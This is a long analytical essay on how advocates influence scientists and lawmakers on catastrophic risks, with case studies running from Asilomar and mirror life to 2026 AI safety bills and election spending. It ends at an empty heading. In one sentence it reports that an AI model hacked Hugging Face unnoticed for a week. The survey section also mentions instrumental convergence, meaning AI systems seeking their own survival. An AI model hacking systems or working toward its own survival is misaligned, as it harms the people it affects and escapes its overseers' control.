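Some specialists can lower a risk themselves by changing what they do at work. Advocates try to change what these specialists believe about a danger, get them to hold back their own research, or use them as a channel between governments that distrust each other. Surveys can show whether beliefs have changed, and advocates can measure restraint by the experiments that laboratories stop planning. The best evidence that a channel works is a government adopting an argument that its scientists first heard abroad. Advocates can achieve one of these aims without the others. For example, in 1974, biologists who thought the fears about their work were exaggerated still stopped their experiments.

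### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He planned to put the combined DNA into living *E. coli*. The scientist Robert Pollack objected that this could be dangerous. Berg was annoyed and doubtful, but he talked to colleagues and put the experiment on hold. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes what happened next.

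At a research conference in 1973, Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to combine DNA from any two organisms. The audience was excited and worried, and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. The academy set up a committee under Berg, which in July 1974 asked scientists everywhere to put off three types of experiment until a conference could assess them. The committee kept the list short partly so that others would accept it. Nobody had the power to enforce the pause, but Grace finds that everyone observed it.

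The conference took place seven months later at Asilomar, in California. The scientists ended the pause and proposed several levels of precaution, stricter for riskier experiments, but still ruled out a few experiments. Some precautions were physical, and others relied on bacteria that were meant to be too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biology, then made its guidelines a condition of its grants. Companies did not have to follow the guidelines, but they followed them more rigorously than most universities did, because they had strong incentives to comply and more money for safety. The NIH relaxed the rules as evidence of safety came in. In August 2026 it proposed replacing them with a policy on all biological hazards (*Request for Comment*, 2026).

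Self-interest helped the scientists agree. Many expected Congress to write the rules if they did not. On the last night a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research hurt somebody. The talk scared the audience, who backed a set of recommendations the next day. Berg also credits the programme, which covered new science as well as risks, and the many journalists present, who made it hard to portray the conference as secret. He organised the conference, so he is not a neutral judge of why it went well.

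The conference achieved its immediate goals, but nobody can tell whether it would have prevented a disaster, because the research turned out to be fairly safe. Grace gives an example of how little the precautions might have helped. If a dangerous organism would otherwise escape about once a month, halving the chance would make it escape about once every two months. This would halve the harm from an organism that causes a stomach ache, but would delay the harm from one that destroys civilisation by only about a month. The weakened bacteria were also hardier than their designers believed. The clearest benefit was better laboratory safety, since many newcomers to the field had never learned to handle microbes.

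The pause shows that a field can stop for seven months when it expects to start again, but the same people probably would not have stopped for good even if the danger had looked worse. Most of them wanted to do the experiments, and several noticed that scientists tended to consider their own work safe and other people's risky. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if they had affected his own research. The organisers declined to publish a dissenting working group's views at length, perhaps because visible disagreement might have encouraged outsiders to take control.

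### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to infect it. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, but Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that it might become possible in 10 to 30 years.

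The scientists who warned about mirror life analysed the risks before raising the alarm. Dozens of experts, including two Nobel laureates, worked on the analysis for months, according to a news report reposted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. The group included people who knew how to build a mirror cell and specialists in immunity, ecology and biosecurity. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a short warning in *Science* alongside a 299-page technical report, which let doubters check the analysis.

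Some of the scientists who warned against mirror life gave up their own plans to create it. Kate Adamala, the lead author, had been one of four principal investigators on a US government grant for mirror-cell research, as Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* recounts. Other co-authors had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Giving up a project is better evidence of sincere belief than signing a letter, but these scientists could still use their skills on other projects. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota, where Adamala works, reported an ordinary synthetic cell that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations.

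The Straits Times article *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, by organisers of a September meeting in Singapore, describes three main institutional responses as of late 2026. In March a scientific board that advises the UN secretary-general called the risks extraordinarily high and recommended a global forum on rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a worldwide moratorium. In July the US government prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms. There is no binding international ban. Of the three bodies, only the US government has authority over research, and its measure does not cover most privately funded work.

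The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the prohibition is in a footnote to a wider American policy on dangerous research. The government would probably have adopted the wider policy without the scientists' warning, since that policy grew out of an older dispute about viruses. Officials would have been much less likely to think of adding mirror organisms by themselves, so the footnote is fairly good evidence of the scientists' influence. The number of meetings about mirror organisms is weaker evidence, because the scientists' own organisation, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, helped to arrange many of them. For example, it asked the National Academies in Washington to hold a workshop.

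Scientists still disagree about how much research to stop. Mirror-image molecules can make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and some of the methods for making them would also help build a mirror cell. *Mirror Life* (2025), a blog post on the debate, describes a dispute in *Nature* over where the limit should be, including an essay by Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image enzymes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting work on laws and treaties at the same time, because these take so long.

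It is too early to say that the restraint has worked. Nobody could have made a mirror bacterium by 2026 even without it, so evaluators have to look at what laboratories plan. The scientists who wrote the warning do not believe that anyone is actively trying to make one, but according to Homeland Security Newswire's summary of the RAND report, some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. Both may be true if those laboratories have dropped the goal or have not started on it. Funders could find out by asking laboratories for written commitments and checking new grant applications against them.

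### Why scientists held back

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Mirror life, 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of laboratories | Few by today's standards, but growing fast as the method became easy | Very few, and none known to be building a mirror cell |
| Money at stake | Mostly public grants, with a few companies already interested | Some public grants, and no product that needs a living mirror cell |
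| Stage of the technology | Scientists could do the experiments at once | At least a decade away |
| What scientists gave up | Three types of experiment for seven months | A long-term goal, with no date for resuming |

The biologists of 1974 had promising experiments ready to run, so they gave up more in the short term than the mirror-life scientists, who gave up a distant goal, but perhaps for ever. The only available figure for the money at stake is small, at nearly $4 million in total for two American grants in 2019. It comes from Particle News' *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning*, an automated news summary. Companies changed the politics of recombinant DNA soon after Asilomar. Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and Berg believes that the prospect of profits later ended political interest in a ban. He advises publicly funded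 scientists to reach agreement with the public before companies invest.

Mint's article lists five conditions that made the mirror-life pause hold. The field agreed that the harm could not be contained, no companies had invested, the community was small, no government was racing to be first, and the pioneers were willing to stop. The article suggests that the pause might have failed if any condition had been missing. One case cannot show that every condition was needed, and the 1974 pause held even though many scientists doubted the danger. The list is more useful as a warning about AI, where companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars and governments want to stay ahead.

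Self-governance can fail even in a small field. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* identifies only six broadly comparable cases, including a 1939 attempt by Leo Szilard and other physicists to keep results on nuclear fission out of the journals. Only a few groups were doing the work, and many of the physicists feared a German bomb. But Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its results anyway, and the agreement collapsed. American physicists had more success from 1940, when journal editors helped to hold back papers. The Center on Long-Term Risk also finds that self-governance is more likely when such gatekeepers support it and there is a threat of government action. At Asilomar the main gatekeeper was the NIH, although researchers kept to the pause before the NIH had made any rules.

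### The dispute over enhanced pathogens

In 2011 the public learned that two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Defenders of such work said it would help health agencies recognise dangerous strains early. Critics feared that an escaped virus could start a pandemic. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in the work, but they did not resume it for a year.

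On 14 July 2014 a group of scientists, the Cambridge Working Group, met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and asked for limits on creating new potential pandemic pathogens until somebody had credibly assessed the risks and benefits. Their statement cited three accidents that had just been in the news. In June the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) had disclosed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax. On 1 July a worker had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom. On 11 July the CDC had admitted sending out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1.

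That October the White House suspended new funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible, and ordered a study of the risks and benefits. This was close to what the group had requested three months earlier, but the accidents are another obvious explanation for the decision, and the government mentioned them in its announcement.

The details of the decision help to separate the effect of the accidents from that of the group. The accidents alone could explain why officials tightened safety in government laboratories. They explain less well why officials also suspended a type of experiment that none of the three accidents had involved. Somebody had to connect careless storage of smallpox with flu research at universities, and the group did so in public. However, officials had been arguing about these experiments since 2011 and might have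 made the connection without help. A draft of the suspension from before 14 July would be strong evidence against the group's influence, and an internal memo justifying the decision with the group's statement would be strong evidence for it. Most plausibly, the accidents opened a policy window and the group had a proposal ready.

The government ended the suspension in December 2017 and introduced a special review for the riskiest projects. By early 2019 reviewers had approved new bird-flu experiments by both Kawaoka and Fouchier. The critics gained a delay of about three years and a review process, but they did not persuade the scientists doing the work. Some of those scientists had joined a rival group, Scientists for Science, in July 2014 to defend the research. This is the clearest difference from mirror life, where several of the scientists with the most to give up helped write the warning.

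American rules on high-risk biological research have become much stricter since 2025. President Trump signed an executive order that May, and the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) followed in July 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which covers several ways of making a biological agent more harmful. The policy applies to any agent that could cause serious harm to society, while earlier rules relied mainly on lists of specific agents. Researchers who break it can lose federal funding for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

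The 2014 statement deserves little direct credit for rules written more than a decade later. By then the covid pandemic had killed millions of people, and many politicians suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory. The new rules are also not a clear victory for the critics. Even some scientists who favour tighter regulation think the wording is too vague, as SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports. Another gap is that federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research, apart from work with certain listed pathogens and toxins, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

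### Pugwash and missile defence

Scientists can also carry arguments between governments. The best-known example is the Pugwash Conferences, which grew out of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto and may have influenced the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

The argument in this case was that defending a country against missiles could make everyone less safe. If a defence can stop half of an enemy's 1,000 warheads, the enemy can build another 1,000 and get as many through as before. Both sides will have spent heavily without making a war any less deadly. American scientists explained this to Soviet colleagues during the 1960s, at Pugwash meetings and in a smaller study group linked to them. Soviet leaders did not accept it at first. When Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, made the case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and attack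 was not. Five years later the two governments agreed to defend no more than two sites each, with at most 100 interceptors per site.

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a review of the historical literature, *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019), to find out how much difference the Pugwash conferences had made. Open Philanthropy concluded from the review that Pugwash has a strong claim to have influenced international politics, particularly the 1963 test ban and the 1972 treaty. People closely involved in each negotiation directly credited Pugwash. Gorbachev also told Joseph Rotblat, a founder of Pugwash, that its scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons.

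Testimony from negotiators is valuable because they knew which arguments had come up, but some of them may have attended Pugwash meetings or had friends who did. Gorbachev's remark is weaker evidence, because he praised Carl Sagan in much the same way.

Pugwash influenced the test ban negotiations but did not determine their result. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed using sealed, automatic earthquake detectors to check for secret underground explosions. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept a few that December. The two governments still could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so the 1963 treaty left out underground tests and did not need the detectors. The proposal may still have built some trust.

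The 1972 treaty has several rival explanations. Soviet leaders had heard the case against missile defence from McNamara. Their own system around Moscow was expensive and unlikely to stop a large attack. In 1969 the US Senate narrowly approved an American system, which gave the Soviet government a reason to bargain. Even if scientists did change the Soviet position, American negotiators might have proposed similar limits anyway.

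An evaluator can break the claim that the Pugwash conferences produced the treaty into steps and estimate how likely each is if the earlier ones happened. Suppose she thinks it 60% likely that Soviet scientists learned the argument mainly at the conferences, 80% likely that they passed it on to officials, 40% likely that this changed the government's position, and 50% likely that the treaty would otherwise have been much weaker or would not have existed. Multiplying these gives about a 10% chance that the conferences made such a difference. That is too low to claim confidently that Pugwash produced the treaty, but it would still be impressive for a series of conferences.

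Better records could change these guesses, but few may exist. Rubinson lists the privacy of the conferences and the organisation's complex structure among the obstacles to research. Privacy probably helped make the meetings useful, because a Soviet physicist could say things there that he could not say in public. It also lets supporters attribute a great deal to conversations nobody recorded. In a book on Pugwash, Christiansen and Simonen (2025) describe its impact on world politics as "modest".

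### What AI researchers believe

Advocates worried about AI have spent much of their effort on researchers' beliefs. In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers, presented them with standard arguments that advanced AI could threaten humanity, and asked for their views. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the 2025 survey of AI experts, drew on 42 of the transcripts to identify common objections, including that human-level AI is too far away to worry about and that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves. Knowing the actual objections is more useful to advocates than a general impression that experts are sceptical.

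In a follow-up, Gates and Collin Burns asked a small group of machine learning researchers to read and rate several texts about the danger. The researchers preferred technical pieces written by and for machine learning researchers to philosophical ones. This is a sensible guide to what to send researchers, but a text they like may still not persuade them. The experts in the 2025 survey rated Stuart Russell's warning the most convincing text, but it did not significantly change their beliefs.

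The same survey found a link between knowledge and concern. Only 21% of the experts knew at least a fair amount about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The more familiar experts were with it, the less likely they were to call catastrophic risks overstated. They were also asked about "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew that term well, 15% thought misbehaving AI systems could always be turned off, compared with 41% of the others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

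If so, advocates should teach the concepts. But the survey can't show that teaching would work, because worry may lead to familiarity rather than the reverse. People who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, while somebody who finds the first article unconvincing probably won't read ten more and learn the vocabulary.

The mix of people in the sample could also produce such a link. About 9% of respondents worked on AI safety, most of them from a single fellowship programme in the field. In a hypothetical group of 100 experts, ten are safety researchers who all know the concepts and are all worried. Of the other 90, 18 know the concepts and 72 do not, and half of each group are worried. Overall, 68% of the people who know the concepts are worried (19 of 28), compared with 50% of those who don't. An evaluator would find a gap of 18 percentage points even though learning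 the concepts had changed nobody's mind.

Knowing about instrumental convergence was only weakly correlated with rejecting the view that the risks are overstated (0.23), so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. About 10% of the people who received the survey replied, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject. Of those who replied, 77% already agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many of them may need a practical way to change their work more than another argument for worrying.

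Several of the mirror-life scientists changed their minds after analysing the danger for themselves. That took months of work with specialists from other fields, and those who agreed to it may have been unusually open to persuasion. Advocates could test a similar approach on AI researchers. If a course on AI risk had more applicants than places, the organisers could admit people by lottery and survey all the applicants a year later. If the course raised the share who were worried from 50% to 70%, they would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect with about 90 people in each group. They should also ask what each person was working on, because researchers may become more worried without changing their work.

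## Briefing lawmakers, lobbying and election spending

A legislator who is worried about a risk can sponsor a bill or vote for one. Votes are public, so evaluators can measure decisions as well as opinions. Political scientists have run a few field experiments on lawmakers, which randomise a real activity, such as telephoning legislators, and measure real behaviour. These experiments dealt with subjects such as bullying, smoking and college grants, so advocates have to judge how far the results apply to catastrophes.

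### Calls and emails from constituents

In 2011 the Michigan legislature was considering a bill requiring every school to adopt an anti-bullying policy. Daniel Bergan and Rick Cole worked with a coalition that supported it. They chose legislators at random to receive 22, 33 or 65 calls from constituents, and the rest were to receive none. A consulting firm phoned the constituents, described the bill and connected anyone willing to their legislator's office. In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) estimate that the calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

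An earlier experiment in New Hampshire found a larger effect. Emails from constituents in favour of smoke-free workplaces raised legislators' support on critical votes by about 20 points (Bergan 2023, *Seeking Policy Impact?*). Each legislator received only about three emails, but a New Hampshire legislator represents about 3,000 people and probably gets little mail.

Bergan (2015) warns in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* that calls would probably have less effect on well-publicised issues that divide the parties. The bullying bill got little press coverage, and its supporters did little other campaigning. It also passed by a wide margin, so the calls changed some votes but not the result.

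*Writing Your Representatives*, a post on an effective altruism forum, uses both experiments to estimate how many messages it would take to change the outcome of a vote. Its median estimates are 17,000 for the Michigan legislature and 2.2 million for the US Congress. Counting the value of volunteers' time, the messages to Congress would cost $58 million, with a plausible range from $4 million to $500 million. The model assumes that every message adds the same amount, but in the Michigan experiment 65 calls did no better than 22. If the first few calls have most of the effect, a campaign should contact every undecided legislator a few times. That advice is hard to apply in Congress, where a member's office typically received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013.

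Campaigners also have to recruit the callers, and frightening people may be a poor way to do it. Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline emailed roughly 101,000 people about climate change. Magee (2020), in *Experiments in Advocacy*, reports that a paragraph on the threat to people's health made readers more favourable to environmental action but cut petition signatures by 13%, while a paragraph on the threat to their food cut signatures by 15%. A film about extinction could likewise persuade its viewers but leave the campaign with fewer callers.

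### Briefings by lobbyists and researchers

Lobbyists have done worse than constituents in these experiments. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. In a southern state, a disabled veteran who knew the legislature well briefed 22 members in their offices. Each briefing covered four veterans' bills, chosen at random from sixteen. Briefing members on a bill made them an estimated 1.2 percentage points less likely to co-sponsor it, with a standard error of 2.1, so a true gain of more than about three points is unlikely. Three more experiments, each covering about 200 legislators in a northern state, found no effect from emails in which lobbyists for colleges asked for tweets supporting student aid or college grants.

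A non-partisan member of the legislature's staff gave the same briefings to other members in the southern state. Those members co-sponsored 26.7% of the bills they were briefed on, compared with 16.3% of bills on which members had no briefing. By chance, the staffer's briefings covered two popular bills unusually often. Adjusting for this cuts the gain from ten percentage points to four, with a standard error of 3.1. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust staff more than lobbyists. An experiment with the same staffer a year earlier supports that conclusion, but this one hardly does, since chance could easily produce a four-point gain.

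The email experiments are also a narrow test of lobbying. In two of them, the lobbyist asked the comparison group to tweet too, so the experiment measured only the effect of adding a one-page research report. In the third, nobody in either group tweeted. The lobbyists arrived after others had drafted the bills, and lobbyists may have more influence over a bill's contents than over who supports it.

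Research findings did change policy in Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) invited a random half of 1,818 mayors going to a convention to a 45-minute session on evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Among municipalities whose mayors were not invited, 32% were sending such letters 15 to 24 months later. Attending the session raised that chance by ten percentage points. Because most invited mayors stayed away, the average effect of an invitation was only about four points, which is the more realistic figure for an advocate planning a briefing.

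### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Who approached whom | What they wanted | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire (Bergan) | Constituents emailed legislators | Votes for smoke-free workplaces | +20 |
| Michigan (Bergan and Cole) | Constituents telephoned legislators | Votes for an anti-bullying bill | +12 |
| Southern state (Camp and colleagues) | An advocate briefed legislators in person | Co-sponsors for veterans' bills | −1.2 |
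| Northern state, three times (Camp and colleagues) | College lobbyists emailed legislators | Tweets for education funding | −1.4, −0.9 and 0 |
| Brazil (Hjort and colleagues) | Researchers and a mayors' association invited mayors to a talk | Reminder letters to taxpayers | +10 for attending, about +4 for an invitation |

Constituents can vote a legislator out, which a college lobbyist usually cannot do. The Brazilian researchers had no votes to offer either, but they spoke through an association the mayors trusted, and a mayor can start sending letters without a parliament's approval. The letters were cheap, and presumably few people would organise to stop them. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most.

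For catastrophic risks, the results are most encouraging where one official can adopt a cheap measure that few people oppose. A health minister who could require public laboratories to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders is in much the same position as the mayors. A senator deciding on a bill that AI companies are fighting is in a very different position, because she already hears from paid lobbyists on both sides and would hardly notice 22 calls among the week's messages. The experiments also measured only one or two contacts, whereas many lobbyists say their influence comes from years of acquaintance, which no one has tested in a randomised experiment.

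### The Nunn-Lugar programme

The strongest claimed success for briefing lawmakers dates from 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up and its tens of thousands of nuclear weapons were spread across several republics. The Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation paid for Ash Carter, a Harvard professor who later became US defence secretary, to study the danger. In *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors, Ruhl (2023) treats the result as a model of how a small grant can redirect a government's budget.

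That autumn Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate's armed services committee, and his counterpart in the House proposed spending up to $1 billion of the defence budget on aid to the Soviet Union. They dropped the plan in mid-November because colleagues did not want to vote for foreign aid during a recession. On 19 November, Carter presented his findings to Nunn and a Republican senator, Richard Lugar, at a meeting with Carnegie's president. Two days later the senators brought colleagues from both parties together over breakfast to hear the case. On 25 November the Senate passed a narrower plan, aimed mainly at securing and dismantling weapons, by 86 votes to 8. The final law provided $500 million.

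The programme later helped eliminate more than 7,500 nuclear warheads, thousands of missiles and other delivery systems, and nearly 1,000 tons of chemical weapons. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all the nuclear weapons on their territory by the end of 1996.

The Soviet collapse may well have produced such a programme anyway. Ruhl acknowledges that both senators were already considering legislation. In September President Bush had offered to discuss safe storage and dismantling with the Soviet government. A superpower losing control of its arsenal would have alarmed Congress even without a Harvard study.

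But the Soviet Union had been visibly falling apart since August, so its collapse alone doesn't explain why the Senate supported in late November something close to what Congress had rejected two weeks earlier. The proposal had changed in those two weeks. It now concerned loose warheads rather than general aid, and Carter's study supplied much of the argument for it. He also advised on the drafting. The grants therefore probably made the law come sooner and gave it a clearer purpose, which could have mattered a great deal in 1992, when control of the weapons was most uncertain. It is less likely that the programme would never have existed without them.

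By Ruhl's figures, the two foundations spent about $10 million and the government spent $5 billion by 2005. He gives the foundations 10% of the credit, a share he calls subjective. This implies that each dollar of grants produced $50 of government spending, and that each million dollars of grants led to the destruction of about 75 warheads. The calculation credits the original grants with thirteen years of spending, although Congress had to approve new money every year. It also covers only a famous success. If foundations had made twenty grants of this size and only this one had worked, each dollar would have produced $2.50.

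Nunn and Lugar had advantages that campaigners on AI lack. Officials already accepted the danger, the money came from an existing budget, and no American industry stood to lose. The Soviet government, and later the Russian one, also wanted the help.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has briefed politicians on a larger scale. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), Leticia García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, describes meeting more than 70 members of the British parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures between late 2024 and May 2025. Most knew AI only from occasional use of chatbots. By December 2025, more than 100 politicians had backed ControlAI's statement, which refers to the risk of extinction and calls for binding rules on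 the most powerful systems.

This is a lot of support for a small organisation to win in about a year, especially for a statement that mentions extinction. It shows that politicians will discuss the subject if somebody asks them. But fewer than one in ten of those who could have signed have done so, and many of the supporters sit in the House of Lords, which can debate and delay bills but rarely gets its own passed into law. The politicians who agreed to a meeting may also have been the ones most open to the argument.

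No law has followed. The Labour government had promised rules for the most powerful AI models when it took office in 2024, before most of the briefings, and ControlAI's statement asks ministers to keep that promise. Even if a bill had followed, it would have been hard to tell whether ControlAI had influenced it. The lack of a bill suggests that support for the statement has not yet changed the government's priorities, though it may have stopped ministers from quietly abandoning the promise.

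ControlAI could learn more about the effect of its briefings by choosing at random which MPs to invite first. Suppose 5% of MPs would raise the danger in a debate or written question within six months anyway, and an invitation to a briefing increased that to 15%. A trial would need about 140 MPs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and the House of Commons has 650. ControlAI also offers supporters a form letter to send to their representatives. *Writing Your Representatives* notes that the letter expresses general concern instead of naming a bill, so an evaluator has no vote to check.

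### AI safety bills

American states have passed AI safety laws, but Britain and the US Congress have not. The first big attempt, California's SB 1047, failed. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test whether the models could cause a disaster, keep a way of shutting them down and hire outside auditors. It would also have let the state sue developers over serious harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several large investors opposed it. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, saying that it singled out models for their size and cost rather than for how people used them.

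Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, tried again in 2025 with SB 53. He drew on published recommendations from a group of experts Newsom had appointed, which stressed openness. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require audits or a means of shutting models down. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

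Wiener got his law by asking for less, using experts the governor had chosen and winning over a company the law would cover. He made all three changes at once, so comparing the two bills can't establish which mattered most. The weaker bill may have been the better choice. If it lowered the risk by a third as much as SB 1047 would have but was four times as likely to become law, its expected reduction in risk was larger.

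New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. According to WYSU (2026), it requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Legislators passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Supporters of regulation have since looked to other states, including Illinois, whose legislature has an AI safety bill, SB 315.

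Laws like these have limits even when companies obey them, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* describes a September 2026 letter in which ten members of Congress pointed out that OpenAI did not know for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face.

#### The 99–1 vote

Advocates won their most lopsided vote in Congress by blocking a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI rules. The technology industry and its allies added the ban to the federal budget bill in 2025, and the Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1 (ynet, 2026).

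The margin makes support for AI safety look stronger than it was. The clause had serious backing until the last days, and some senators who had supported it voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. The clause's opponents included Republican governors defending their states' powers, child-safety groups, and musicians worried about imitations of their voices. People who feared extinction were a small part of this coalition and needed the rest of it. The victory was also incomplete, because in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to challenge state AI laws in court.

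#### Federal bills

Blocking a federal bill is easier than passing one, because passage requires a majority in the House, usually 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. On 16 September 2026, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, twenty organisations wrote to the Senate, which was working on a framework for AI. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation as ARI (2026), asked for binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The ten House members made their own appeal that week, just before the House recessed until after the November elections.

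The White House chose a voluntary accord, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls and use outside auditors. The outside audits resemble those the organisations wanted, but no one can enforce the accord, and the letter had already said that voluntary commitments would fall short. An evaluator could count the accord as a partial success or as a way of avoiding a law.

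Congress had not passed a general AI safety law when Americans voted in November. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control the House, where several members have promised tougher treatment of technology companies, but supporters of a safety law will still need Republican votes in the Senate and the support of a president who has repeatedly spoken against restricting AI.

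### Money in the 2026 elections

Both sides also tried to change who sits in Congress. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Its main donors are the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife. It wants a single federal framework instead of state rules. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported that two former members of Congress, one from each party, then founded a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who favour regulation.

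Public First also has a commercial backer. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First's parent group. The contest was therefore partly between rival AI companies and their investors, who could gain or lose from the rules.

#### Reconciling the totals

Published totals differ because they cover different dates and different kinds of spending. Super PACs must report to the Federal Election Commission when they pay for advertisements for or against a candidate, and Citation Needed tracks these filings. An analysis of the filings by The Intercept, summarised in the newsletter HR NEWS (2026), found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on party primaries. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* puts Leading the Future's share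 at $27.4 million, which leaves about $23.3 million for Public First. The totals in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) are much higher.

| Spending | Leading the Future | Public First | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| On candidates, to early July | $24.7 million | $20.8 million | Citation Needed |
| On candidates, all primaries | $27.4 million | About $23.3 million | UA.News and HR NEWS |
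| On candidates, general election to 26 October | $7.4 million | $1.1 million | HR NEWS |
| Wider totals after the election | At least $54 million | More than $63 million | NDTV Profit |

The second and third rows add up to about $34.8 million for Leading the Future and $24.4 million for Public First. The wider totals probably include the last days of the campaign, advertisements about issues rather than candidates, and gifts to other groups, such as the $3 million Public First gave to a committee supporting Scott Wiener's run for Congress. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because both networks have non-profit arms that do not have to name their donors, and Public First supplied its own total.

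Leading the Future spent more on candidates directly, but Public First spent more on the wider count. In a third comparison, reported by ynet citing Politico, supporters of regulation outspent the industry's side by $44.4 million to $27.9 million. The $27.9 million is close to what Leading the Future spent on primaries alone, and the $44.4 million is too large to be Public First's direct spending, so the two figures probably don't measure the same thing.

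Filings can also leave out who ends up with the money. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that an ethics group alleged two of Leading the Future's committees sent over 90% of their spending to two companies registered at mail centres.

#### The Bores race

Leading the Future's first big target was Alex Bores, the state legislator who co-sponsored the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Filings show that its network spent about $8.2 million opposing him and Public First's network spent $13.2 million supporting him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who led 39.1% to 35% with 85% of votes counted.

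The industry could claim a win, but Lasher also had the governor's endorsement and $10 million from a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Some observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by letting him run as the industry's enemy. Nobody can tell how Bores would have done if neither network had spent anything.

Leading the Future had also wanted to scare other politicians away from regulation, but that effort seems to have gone badly. After the race, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. In Florida, the network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect and then supported state AI rules that the network's donors opposed.

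#### Wins and losses

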